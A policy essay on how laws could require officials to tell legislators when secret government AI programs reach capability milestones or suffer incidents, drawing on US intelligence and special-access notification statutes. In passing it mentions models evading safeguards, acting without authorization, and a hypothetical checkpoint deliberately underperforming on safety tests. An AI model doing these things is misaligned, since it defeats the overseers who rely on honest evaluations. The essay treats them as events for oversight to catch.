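# Requiring governments to notify legislators when state AI programs reach capability milestones

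## The parts of a notification duty and the programs it would cover

A notification duty legally requires an executive official to tell named legislators something by a set time. Legislatures use such duties to keep track of secret executive work, such as espionage and classified weapons programs. A statute could similarly require the head of an agency to tell legislators when an AI system that the government builds or runs reaches a defined level of capability, or when something goes badly wrong with it.

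A duty to notify legislators is weaker than a requirement to get their approval, because the official can go ahead even if they object, as long as they hear of it in time. Notice lets legislators use powers they already hold. They can call the official to a hearing, cut off the program's money or change the law, but only if they know the program exists. A notification duty may also be easier to enact because it is weaker, since an administration that would never let a committee license its laboratories might accept a duty to report on them.

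### Six parts

A notification duty has six parts: a trigger, a person who must know of the trigger, a deadline, a recipient, required content and a consequence. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that contains most of them, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in 2026. The bill would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to report to the Defense Department rather than to Congress, but its drafters had to settle the same points.

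The trigger is the event that creates the duty to notify. One trigger in the bill is a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and a thief would need to run it. Another is a material vulnerability or worrying conduct by the model. Both are incidents, meaning unplanned events that cause or could cause harm. Milestones could also trigger a duty on a government program. These are stages that its managers plan or can foresee, such as the end of a training run or a particular test score.

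The drafter of a notification duty has to decide whose knowledge of an event triggers it. Under the Banks–Gillibrand bill, the trigger is the contractor's discovery. In a government program, the first person to know may be an engineer several layers below the official who must give notice. If only the official's knowledge counts, the duty doesn't begin until the official hears of the event, which may take a long time.

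The bill requires a company to give notice within 72 hours of discovering a national security incident. For vulnerabilities and worrying conduct, the company has seven days, but the period starts only when it discovers that the issue is material. A company that takes a month to judge an issue material therefore still has the full seven days to give notice.

The notice could go to a whole chamber, a committee or a handful of leaders. The companies would have to disclose, among much else, who has access to the weights, any suspected incidents, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete. Drafters can easily neglect the content of a notice, and a loosely worded statute might allow a single line saying that a program "has completed a planned evaluation",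 which would give legislators nothing to act on.

The consequence is what happens if officials fail to give notice. For example, a 2026 Illinois law requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $3 million for each violation, according to Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026), in *AI*, the July edition of a Washington policy newsletter. Fines work on companies but work poorly on government departments, which would pay them with public money, so a duty on officials needs some other means of enforcement.

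### Secrecy, committees and models

Governments classify information when they judge that its release would damage national security. In the United States the main levels are confidential, secret and top secret. To read a classified document, a person needs both clearance at the right level and a need to know, meaning that their work requires the information. Special access programs limit access more strictly than is normal for their level.

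Congress does most of its supervision through committees. Authorizing committees write the laws that create programs and set their terms, while appropriations committees decide how much money the programs receive. Each chamber also has an intelligence committee, which oversees the spy agencies and does much of its work in closed session. A single AI program may deal with all three kinds of committee, and the official who runs it may need different things from each. Darío Gil, the Energy Department under secretary who directs the government's main program of AI for science, told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that he wanted Congress both to appropriate more money for research and to pass a law codifying his program.

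A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its day, so the standard rises whenever someone releases a better model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Legislators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Hecht and colleagues note that the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois all use compute thresholds to define which models they cover. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human help.

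### What governments run today

The Genesis Mission is the United States government's largest public AI program. President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025 with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The Secretary of Energy runs it, and the president's science adviser provides general leadership. Its core is a computing platform that combines cloud services, federal scientific data and the national laboratories' supercomputers. The Department of Energy is to use the platform to train "domain-specific foundation models", which are large models for particular scientific fields, and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

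The Genesis Mission's projects so far are applied science. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 297 in the first year, including a simulation of a fusion device, a larger database of RNA structures, and a shared system for designing and running particle accelerators. Universities lead most of the projects, and the national laboratories lead 87 of the first 278, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. The program also has a military purpose. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, partly to design and certify weapons components faster, according to Hecht, Vitek and colleagues (2026) in *AI*, the newsletter's August edition.

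None of this amounts to a government frontier model. Much of the general-purpose AI comes from outside the government. Industry has pledged about $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar support, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, and Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors. But the government could move closer to having a frontier model of its own. The order calls for computers that can support large-scale model training, and in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil spoke of building AI supercomputers and preparing data to train "next generation" AI. A department with the machines, data and staff for scientific models has much of what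 it would need to build a general-purpose one.

The order requires the secretary to report to the president once a year on the platform's status and capabilities, its research results and its partnerships. It does not provide for a copy to Congress. Gil told FedScoop that he shares details with the relevant committees, gives them demonstrations and offers technical help. He also depends on Congress for funding. Both chambers had rejected a White House request for a $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft of November 2026 recommended about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work. His need for funding gives him a strong incentive to show legislators what works, but a much weaker one to volunteer failures or results that might alarm them. Officials running a classified program with a secure budget would have even less reason to volunteer information.

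The Pentagon buys its frontier models. In 2025 it announced contracts with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. In May 2026 it made new agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Vincent reports that these companies are to deploy their AI on the department's classified networks. The department left out Anthropic, with which it was in open dispute over limits on military use. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, directs the national security agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors quickly and to build high-security computing facilities for future systems. A supplier usually knows before any official does that a new model has become more capable. A notification duty on the Pentagon would therefore have to cover information held by its suppliers, or apply to something the department does itself,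 such as putting a model into service.

Executive Order 14409, signed by the president on June 2, 2026, and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the government early access to AI models before their release. Under the order, agencies develop a classified process for testing the models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency determines the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model in progress qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The process is voluntary, and the order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

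The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the arrangement as a "voluntary notification and review window" and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow. Companies notify the executive branch. The order gives Congress no role in this process and does not require agencies to put their own models through the tests.

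People disagree about how voluntary the scheme is in practice. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argues that it has in effect become a licence. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public. Two weeks later OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. Conner concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. His evidence is circumstantial, but it suggests that a party required only to give notice may start to wait for permission if the recipient can hurt it in other ways. The same could happen between an agency and the committee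 that sets its budget.

Conner also reports that the administration finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and that several senators wrote to ask for information about it. They could ask because the order itself was public. If the whole scheme had been classified, they would have needed someone to tell them it existed.

The newest body in the field is the "Super Intelligence Force". In October 2026 the president put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country ahead in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). None of its announced tasks involves training AI systems.

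Judging by public sources, no state appears to train its own frontier model. The frontier developers that the Center for American Progress lists are all companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and China's DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The Chinese case is less clear-cut because the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found state policy and capital behind the spread of Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), although backing a company is different from running the training. The list is also poor evidence about secret state programs, since a classified program would not appear on it.

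Proposals for a larger state role are easier to find. Order 14363 compares the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for public ownership of the firms because he believes oligarchs should not control a technology he likens to a weapon of mass destruction. Axios relayed a report that the administration had held preliminary talks with AI companies about federal equity stakes. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats calls for central management or state ownership as a habit that returns with every major technology, and Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. The case for a notification duty does not depend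 on how this dispute is resolved. The duty would impose little burden if no government ever built a frontier model, and legislators would find it much harder to write once a secret program was under way.

### The example project

An imaginary program, the example project, makes it easier to see where a rule works and where it fails. The Energy Department runs the project, and its existence and results are classified. It trains general-purpose frontier models jointly with laboratories that contractors operate for the department. Several times a year, the staff save a copy of the model partway through training, called a checkpoint, and use it inside the program while training continues. They never release a model to the public. The project's director reports to the White House, much as the Secretary of Energy does on the Genesis Mission.

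Each of these features complicates a different part of the duty. Because the project is classified, most legislators cannot simply receive its notices. The people who see the test results work for contractors rather than the government. The project uses several checkpoints each year and has no launch date, so no single day marks when the model became more capable, and a trigger written around "release" or "deployment" might never apply.

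Suppose a contractor's engineer finds in March that the latest checkpoint can break into well-defended networks on its own. A report that followed the Genesis pattern would reach the president at the end of the year. Order 14409 sets up a voluntary framework for AI developers and doesn't require anyone in the project to tell anyone. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would cover contractors of the Defense Department, not of the Energy Department, and the Illinois law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. None of these four instruments would require anyone to tell a member of Congress.

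## Standing duties to inform and event-triggered notice

An older law might cover the example project where those four instruments do not. The U.S. Code's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees*, which dates from 1977, requires the Secretary of Energy to keep the committees that oversee the department "fully and currently informed" of the secretary's activities. This is a standing duty, a continuing obligation to keep legislators informed about a whole field of activity rather than a list of events. The Banks–Gillibrand bill instead uses event-triggered notice, which is due only when a listed event occurs, such as the theft of a company's model weights. Under a standing duty, an official must decide what to report even when no particular event has occurred.

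### From atomic energy to intelligence

The wording goes back to the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, and required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed" of the commission's activities. The committee also received all bills that dealt mainly with atomic energy, so if the commission withheld information, it risked offending the people who handled its legislation. In 1977 Congress abolished the joint committee and had the Secretary of Energy report to the ordinary committees instead.

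By then the phrase was in use in intelligence oversight. The Senate included it in the 1976 resolution that set up its intelligence committee, and Congress put it into statute in 1980. Before 1980, the only statutory duty to report on intelligence came from the Hughes–Ryan Amendment of 1974, under which presidents reported the CIA's covert operations (secret efforts to influence events abroad) to as many as eight committees. The 1980 law cut the recipients to the two intelligence committees but extended the duty to all intelligence activities.

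The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980), the report that accompanied the bill, describes an "affirmative duty" for officials to volunteer information as well as answer questions. The committee thought the phrase had served the atomic energy committee well for over thirty years. It added that it had never needed a subpoena while working under the same words. This is weak evidence, since a committee has no reason to subpoena papers about a program it has not heard of.

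The 1980 law placed the duty to inform Congress on the director of central intelligence and the heads of agencies. Congress extended it to the president in 1991. According to *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence* (Cumming 2006), the Senate committee reasoned that the president has authority over every department and may be the only person who knows of some activities. The same reasoning applies to the example project, whose director reports to the White House.

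### Sections 3091 and 3092

Sections 3091 and 3092 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code now contain the duty to inform Congress about intelligence activities. Section 3091 requires the president to ensure that the two congressional intelligence committees stay fully and currently informed of U.S. intelligence activities, "including any significant anticipated intelligence activity". The president must also ensure that the committees hear promptly of any illegal intelligence activity and any steps to correct it.

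Section 3092 of the U.S. Code applies to the director of national intelligence and the head of every department or agency involved in intelligence activities. The duty covers work that others carry out "for or on behalf of" an agency, so an agency can't avoid it by hiring a contractor. The same officials must also give either committee any material on these activities that it requests for its work, including the legal basis for an activity.

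Section 3091 expressly allows the executive to start an activity without the committees' approval. The clause descends from a 1976 request by Senator Howard Baker, who wanted the new Senate committee to be consulted beforehand but to have no veto. Consultation alone seems to have had some effect. Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, testified in 1980 that the committees' reviews had influenced how his agency carried out covert actions, and that the influence was "absolutely" beneficial. William Colby, a former director, said that discussing plans beforehand gave the executive a sense of how Congress would react. Both men were speaking to the committee that oversaw the CIA, so they had some reason to describe its role favorably.

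The statute doesn't define "significant". The Senate committee's 1980 report borrowed a test from 1976, under which an anticipated activity is significant if it has policy implications, for example because it would cost a great deal or affect relations with other countries. Day-to-day work under an existing policy does not count. A Senate report of 1991, which Cumming quotes, added "important new program initiatives". A government's first frontier model would pass these tests easily if it counted as an intelligence activity. That model's fifth checkpoint might not, even if it is the one that can break into defended networks, because an official could call it day-to-day work on a program the committees already knew about.

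Section 3092 also covers any "significant intelligence failure". The 1980 report gives as examples major errors in analysis or prediction, breakdowns in technical collection systems, and failures to protect sensitive sources and methods. The theft of an intelligence agency's model might fit the last of these, but a model acting without authorization does not clearly fit any of them. Reports on failures and on significant anticipated activities must be in writing, state the relevant facts, and explain why the matter is significant, so a report that mentioned only "a planned evaluation" would be insufficient.

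Officials owe the duty in section 3092 only so far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting classified information about sensitive intelligence sources and methods "or other exceptionally sensitive matters". A reluctant official could fit almost any secret program into those last words. The Senate committee read a similar limit in the 1980 bill much more narrowly. It accepted that in extremely rare circumstances an agency might withhold "certain sensitive aspects" of an operation. In its hypothetical example, an ally has a source in the cabinet of Ruritania and will share the source's information only if no one but the president and the director learns who the source is. The committee would not ask for the name, but it would have every right to learn it if the information turned out to be a Ruritanian deception that harmed the United States.

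Cumming infers that Congress accepted that officials might withhold an operation's details, but never its existence. Section 3091 supports him to some extent, because it bars officials from citing the law as authority to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would itself be an unauthorized disclosure. Practice has been looser than that reading. After September 2001, the Bush administration told only a handful of congressional leaders about the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance, and a 2009 memo from Harvard's Belfer Center lists the proviso among the administration's justifications. Cumming thought such limited notice would appear inconsistent with the law if the program counted as intelligence collection, though he set out how the executive could argue otherwise. An AI statute could avoid this dispute by stating that officials may withhold technical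 details but not the fact that an event occurred.

### The executive's own list

Section 3092 requires the director of national intelligence to set standards for these written reports. Those standards are in Intelligence Community Directive 112, *Congressional Notification*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued the current text in June 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023).

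The directive lists seven kinds of "significant anticipated intelligence activities," including those with a foreseeable and significant risk of exposure and loss of life, extensive reorganizations, collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier ones, and significant activities that the president specifically orders. Significant failures include the large-scale loss of classified intelligence and the possible widespread failure of a collection system. Most of these items still require judgment. An exception is the transfer of equipment worth more than $1 million to a recipient outside the agency, which can be checked against an invoice.

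The directive also lists matters that agencies report "as a matter of policy", including substantial changes in the capabilities or known vulnerabilities of intelligence operations, systems or resources. This is close to a capability trigger, and it would plausibly cover a spy agency's AI model that learned to find software flaws on its own. But the directive sets no threshold for what counts as substantial.

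The head of each agency decides whether an event is reportable. Under the directive, agencies are to presume that written notice is due, and to give it when they are unsure. The directive states that its criteria are not exhaustive, but also that "not every intelligence activity warrants written notification". Its general deadline of 14 days runs from the agency head's final determination that an activity should be reported, so the 14 days never begin if the head never makes that determination.

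Earlier versions gave the agencies even more discretion. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's January 2006 memorandum, *Reporting of Intelligence Activities to Congress*, left significance "at the discretion of" each agency's director, and its only general deadline was "in a timely manner". To count as significant, a new collection technique had to be a "dramatic" departure from earlier practice. The first version of Directive 112, the Office's *Congressional Notification* (2011), lowered the threshold from "dramatic" to "significant" and added the presumption of notice and the 14-day deadline. The executive made these improvements without a vote in Congress and could reverse them the same way.

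### The program disclosed in 2009

In the months after the September 11, 2001 attacks, the CIA began a counterterrorism program and told neither congressional intelligence committee. Leon Panetta, the agency's director, learned of it on June 23, 2009 and ended it that day, according to JURIST's *Cheney ordered CIA to withhold secret program from Congress* (2009). He told both committees in an emergency meeting the next day. The Washington Times (2009) described it as a program to kill foreign terrorist leaders abroad. In 2004, the CIA hired the security company Blackwater to help and spent several million dollars, but the program never found or killed a terrorist, according to the ABA Journal's *CIA Hired Blackwater to Help the Agency Find and Kill Terrorists*.

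Unnamed officials gave the press two explanations for the silence. The Spokesman-Review's *Officials say Cheney told CIA not to discuss program* quotes them as saying that Vice President Dick Cheney had directed the CIA not to inform Congress. They also said that later directors kept quiet because the effort was not far enough along to merit a briefing. The Associated Press reported that Panetta disagreed.

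Neither explanation fits the statute well. It doesn't list an order from the vice president as a ground for withholding information. Its duty to inform extends to "anticipated" activities, so being unfinished doesn't exempt a program. Even the 2006 memorandum listed activities that carried a significant risk of exposure and could cost lives. If the program was a covert action, a separate section applied, but that section also requires officials to keep the committees fully and currently informed.

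The memorandum left the directors to judge what was significant, so they could argue that a program that never got beyond planning and training was too minor to report in any given year. According to the Las Vegas Sun, Pete Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House committee, said the program was "never executed". He also thought Congress would not have approved of it, which is a good reason to want notice at the planning stage. The committee's Democratic chairman, Silvestre Reyes, concluded from Panetta's briefing that officials had misled the committee and in at least one case had "affirmatively lied" to it.

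The House committee spent over a year investigating how agencies notified Congress. In the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Chairman Reyes Statement on Completion of Committee Investigation* (2010), Reyes said the committee had examined sixteen instances, under three administrations, in which the agencies had not given Congress complete, timely and accurate information. The investigation covered the program that Panetta disclosed, but Reyes said publicly only that "certain individuals" had fallen short of the agencies' standards in several instances. Democrats led the inquiry, as Government Executive's *Panel faults agencies on notification of secret activities* (2010) notes, and because the report is classified, the public cannot check its findings or learn whether the committee thought this silence unlawful. The case still shows that an agency can stay silent for almost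 eight years despite a standing duty to inform, since the committees found out because a new director disagreed with his predecessors.

The committee asked the director of national intelligence for a plan to carry out its recommendations, and the first version of Directive 112 appeared a year later. The timing suggests that the inquiry helped produce the stricter list, though the directive doesn't mention it.

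### Arguments for each kind

A standing duty to inform can cover actions by a secret agency that the drafters didn't foresee. The agency also gains nothing by keeping its work just outside a definition. Because the duty continues after the first notice, it suits legislators who ask follow-up questions.

A standing duty to inform is impossible to carry out literally. Section 3092 covers "all" intelligence activities, but the Senate committee acknowledged in 1980 that its right to information did not mean "trucking the entire product of the intelligence community" to its offices each day. Someone has to choose what to report, and this is usually the agency, which may be embarrassed by the events that legislators most need to hear about. A breach is also hard to prove, since an official can nearly always claim to have thought the matter minor.

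Listing the events that require notice lets outsiders check compliance. If a statute required notice whenever a model passed a named test, an inspector could compare the test logs with the notices. A list also makes it easier for junior staff to speak up, because an engineer who thinks Congress should hear of a result can point to an item on the list instead of telling a superior that he has misjudged the result's significance.

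Lists are incomplete, however, and lawyers may argue that lawmakers deliberately left out whatever is missing. Directive 112 guards against this by stating that an event's absence from the list does not settle whether notice is required. Lists also go out of date, and in AI they may do so quickly. Many models may soon pass a test that only the best could pass when the law was written, while new and more worrying abilities have no test.

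The 1980 report contains a partial remedy. The Senate committee intended to tell the executive which categories of activity it wanted to hear about in advance, and to discuss them with officials. A committee with that power could update its list without a new law. But it could hardly name a category it had never heard of, so this arrangement also depends on a broader duty to keep the committee informed.

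### The example project under both

Sections 3091 and 3092 might not apply to the example project, because they cover only "intelligence activities". Section 3091 defines the term to include covert actions and financial intelligence, and Cumming found no further definition in law. A 1991 Senate report described intelligence activities as "the gathering of information". Training a general-purpose model doesn't gather information about anyone, so the Energy Department could reasonably treat it as research.

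The answer might depend on which agency the model is trained for. If the National Security Agency had the laboratories train the model for its own operations, the training would arguably be work "for or on behalf of" an intelligence agency. If the Energy Department trained an identical model for science and the NSA later borrowed a checkpoint to break into foreign networks, probably only the borrowing would count. The committees would then hear about the model only after the NSA had begun to use it.

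The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* describes a similar puzzle from 2012, when CIA Director David Petraeus resigned over an affair and the intelligence committees received no notice before the public announcement. An affair is not an intelligence activity, but the FBI's investigation had begun with the possible hacking of his email, which could have compromised national intelligence. An AI statute should therefore name the activity it covers, such as training or running a model above a certain size, rather than rely on the word "intelligence".

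The 1977 duty on the Secretary of Energy has no such limit on its face. It covers "the activities of the Secretary", whereas the next subsection limits the Defense and State Departments' duty to the national security aspects of nuclear energy. The contrast suggests that Congress meant the secretary's duty to be broader. The secretary could reply that the provision covers only atomic energy because it belongs to a law on that subject. Even on the broad reading, the provision sets no deadline and names no event that requires notice, so a secretary could claim to be keeping the committees informed by giving them regular demonstrations of the project's successes.

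Now suppose a standing duty clearly covers the project when the engineer discovers the checkpoint's hacking ability in March. The director could follow the CIA directors' reasoning and conclude that, because training is unfinished and the result is preliminary, a briefing can wait until the model is ready. Staff already use each checkpoint inside the program, so Congress might hear of the ability months after people had begun to rely on it.

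A list of events would work better here if it included the right one. "Completion of a training run" would not cover the March result, because the checkpoint comes from partway through a run. "Any checkpoint that breaks into a specified test network without human help" would cover it, whether or not the director thought it significant. But if the model began performing badly on purpose in safety tests in June, and no one had thought to list this, only a standing duty would oblige anyone to tell Congress.

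A statute may need both a standing duty to inform legislators about the whole AI program and a list of events that officials must always treat as significant, with a clause stating that the list does not narrow the duty. The director would keep some discretion over unlisted events, and legislators would need a way to see how the director had used it. The CIA's *Reviewing and Reporting Significant DI Activities to Agency Management and Congress*, an internal notice for the agency's analysts, provides for managers to review activities "on the threshold" of notification. A statute could require the AI program to keep a written record of such borderline cases and open it to the committee's cleared staff. Under such a rule, each CIA director after 2001 would have had to write down why the agency's program didn't merit a briefing, or leave a gap in the record that an inspector could find.

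## Notice before a secret program starts

A committee can ask for a program's record of borderline cases only if it knows the program exists. Under Section 119 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon cannot start a special access program, the category for its most secret work, until 30 days after the defense committees receive notice of it. These are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each chamber and each Appropriations committee's defense subcommittee.

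### The 30-day wait

When Congress passed section 119 in 1987, it relied on annual reports to learn about new programs. A program that began just after one report could run for nearly a year before appearing in the next. Congress added the wait in 1990, and it took effect in October 1991.

The committees can't veto a program during the 30 days, and they would rarely have time to pass a law against it. But officials have more reason to listen to objections at this stage than later, because a plan is easier to change than a running program.

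Section 119 contains no exception to the 30-day wait, even for emergencies. However, it doesn't specify what the notice must contain, so a code name and a one-line description might be enough. It also doesn't define when a program starts. An older Pentagon regulation, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, repeated the 30-day rule but let officials place special access controls on a "prospective" program for up to six months before they submitted it for formal approval. The secrecy could therefore begin months before Congress heard of the program, even if the main work did not.

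The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) creates a further difficulty because it defines a special access program as a system of enhanced security measures, rather than the project they protect. The department groups these protections under broad headings called umbrellas and creates new ones only by exception. Officials who want to protect something new must fit it into the existing structure as far as practical. The Pentagon's first frontier model could therefore come under an umbrella that already covers other secret software.

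The secretary or deputy secretary of defense must approve special access protection for anything "new and novel", so a senior official would know about the model. But it is unclear from the directive whether adding the model to an existing umbrella program counts as starting a program under section 119. An AI statute could avoid the question by tying notice to the start of the project, such as the first spending on training, rather than to the security measures around it.

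### Reports after the start

Section 119 also required two annual reports. The first, due by March 1, covered every special access program in the budget. It gave each program's brief description, major milestones, actual cost for every past year, and estimated costs for four years beyond the coming budget. The second, due by February 1, covered only new programs. It explained why each one needed special access status and identified existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission. If two parts of the Pentagon had each been building a frontier model, a committee could have used that information to notice the overlap.

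The secretary must also notify the committees at least 14 days before the department changes a program's classification or makes classified information about it public. The notice must describe the change and give the reasons. In exceptional circumstances the secretary can give less warning, but must still report before the change and explain what was exceptional. The original 1987 law allowed the secretary to report a change in a program's status up to 30 days after it took effect.

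If the department changes its criteria for granting special access status, the secretary must promptly send the committees the new wording and the reasons for it. Without this rule, the department could quietly take a whole class of programs out of section 119 by redefining which programs qualify. Under the rule, if the department decided that AI models no longer qualified, the committees would learn of the new criteria even if nobody told them about any particular model.

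### Waived programs

The government admits that an acknowledged special access program exists but keeps the details secret. It keeps even the existence of an unacknowledged program secret. A waived program is an unacknowledged one for which the secretary of defense has also reduced the information that most members of the defense committees receive.

To waive a reporting requirement, the secretary must determine that including certain information in a report "would adversely affect the national security". The secretary must decide this case by case, so could not issue one waiver for all AI programs. The secretary may then leave the information out of an annual report or a 14-day notice, but must give the chair and the ranking minority member of each defense committee that information and the justification for the waiver. Because section 119 counts the two subcommittees separately, at most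 twelve legislators receive the information.

The test is easy to meet because almost any detail of a secret program could do some harm if it leaked. Section 119 also doesn't provide for anyone outside the department to review the finding.

As section 119 is worded, the waiver does not cover the 30-day wait. The full committees should therefore be told that a waived program is about to start, even if only their leaders receive the details later. Cumming reads the intelligence laws in a similar way, as allowing officials to withhold an operation's details but not its existence. The notice offers limited protection because it might contain little more than a code name.

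### The annual reports that ended in 2021

The requirement to submit both annual reports ended on December 31, 2021, according to a note in the U.S. Code. In 2015, Congress ordered an end, from November 2017, to reports that the Pentagon owed under the annual defense acts. A year later, it let a long list of them, including the two on special access programs, continue until the end of 2021. The list is in section 1061 of the 2017 defense act, which appears as a note to *Title 10* of the U.S. Code. Congress later exempted several other reports from the cutoff, most recently one on the Cooperative Threat Reduction program in December 2024, but not these two.

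Congress's stated reason, given in a House committee report quoted in Wifcon's *Repeal of Certain Department of Defense Reporting Requirements*, was that excessive reporting can cost the Defense Department more than the reports are worth. The committee report describes the 2021 cutoff as covering "a large group" of recurring reports and does not single out secret programs. The lapse therefore looks more like part of a broad effort to reduce reporting than a decision to watch these programs less closely.

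Public sources do not show whether the Pentagon still sends the reports. Its 2024 policy makes the director of its special access office responsible for coordinating annual reviews and reports under "congressional review and reporting requirements", but does not name those requirements. The department may still send the old reports by choice, or because the committees that fund it ask for them. Section 119 no longer requires them, so a future secretary could stop sending them without breaking that section. The waiver has also lost most of its purpose, because the 14-day notices are the only required reports it still covers.

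The 30-day wait remained in force after the cuts to reporting requirements. It is a condition on starting a program rather than a recurring report, and section 1061 doesn't list it. Drafters of an AI statute should expect legislators to cut periodic reports every few years, and might exempt their own reports from general cutoffs in advance.

### Closing the gaps

Section 119 applies only to programs with formal special access status. The Pentagon can also protect secrets with "alternative compensatory control measures", which restrict access more than ordinary classification but less than special access. The U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* (section 119a), which Congress added in 2016, requires similar reports and a 30-day wait for these programs. The act that added it also scheduled the end of the special access reports, but set no end date for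 the new ones. As a result, the law now requires annual reports on these programs but not on the Pentagon's most restricted ones.

Section 119a has an emergency exception that lets a program start immediately if the secretary determines that waiting would cause "exceptionally grave damage to the national security". The secretary must notify the committees within 10 days and justify the decision. In 2021 Congress also barred the secretary and the director of national intelligence from limiting the defense committees' access to classified programs in the committees' jurisdiction, but did not explain how this ban fits with the secretary's power to waive reporting.

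The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, has had its own notice rule since 2000. Section 2426 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires it to notify the defense committees and wait 30 days before it starts a special access program. But the agency's head can waive both requirements after finding that complying would "adversely affect" national security, and then need only inform the committees' chairs and ranking members. That test is much easier to meet than the "exceptionally grave damage" test in section 119a.

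Civilian departments come under section 3348 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 1993. Since 2018, they have had to notify the party leaders in Congress, the committees that authorize and fund the department, and each chamber's main government oversight committee. Under the section's waiver, a department can leave sensitive information out of its report but must then give that information to the same recipients, so it cannot limit a program's details to a few committee leaders as the Pentagon can.

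These laws still did not cover programs outside the named agencies, such as one run from the White House. In 2022 Congress passed section 3348a of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers special access programs and "any similar sensitive program established anywhere in the Federal Government", including one that the president orders. The majority and minority leaders of the Senate, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader must receive notice 30 days before such a program starts, and a briefing before anyone spends money on it. The section contains no waiver.

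Section 3348a is narrower than that definition suggests. It imposes duties only on parts of the government that the other laws do not cover, and it excludes every department that already runs a special access program. Suppose the Energy Department ran a special access program and then gave an AI project equally strict secrecy without formally calling it one. Section 3348 would not apply because the project would lack the formal status, and Section 3348a would not apply because it excludes the whole department. Section 3348a's heading refers to sensitive programs "not covered by other provisions of law", so a committee could argue that Congress meant to include this case, but the definitions favor the department.

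### The example project in five places

In the table below, the example project has special access controls, or equally strict secrecy if a White House office or an intelligence agency runs it. If officials classified it as top secret and added no further controls, the special access laws would not require anyone to tell Congress before it started.

| Who runs the project | Who hears before it starts | Can officials avoid the 30-day wait? | What officials must report afterward |
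|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon (section 119) | Defense committees | No | Changes in classification, but no annual report since 2021 |
| Nuclear security agency (section 2426) | Defense committees, or only their chairs and ranking members after a waiver | Yes, if complying "would adversely affect the national security" | Description, planned milestones and costs each year, plus changes in classification |
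| Civilian department (section 3348) | Party leaders, the department's own committees and the main oversight committees | No | Description and costs each year, plus changes in classification |
| Intelligence agency (sections 3091 and 3092) | Intelligence committees, if the project is a significant anticipated intelligence activity | These two sections set no fixed wait | Whatever the standing duty to inform requires |
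| White House office (section 3348a) | Four party leaders | No | Description and costs each year, plus changes in classification |

Even for the same model, who hears about the project depends largely on which part of the government runs it. The Energy Department runs the example project, so two of the rows could apply. If the department's science office were in charge, the committees that oversee energy research would get notice before the project began. If the nuclear security agency were in charge, section 2426 would require notice to the defense committees instead, and a waiver could limit that notice to eight people. An administration could therefore limit how many legislators know about the project by choosing which office runs it.

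The project's director reports to the White House, but that alone would not move the project into the last row. Section 3348a depends on which part of the government carries out a program, and if the president directed the Energy Department to build a model, the department would still be carrying out the program.

An agency can also fit more than one row. The National Security Agency is both an intelligence agency and part of the Defense Department, so a special access program there could come under section 119 as well as the intelligence laws. An AI statute could remove these differences by tying the duty to notify to the model and naming the same recipients wherever it is trained.

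### After the program has started

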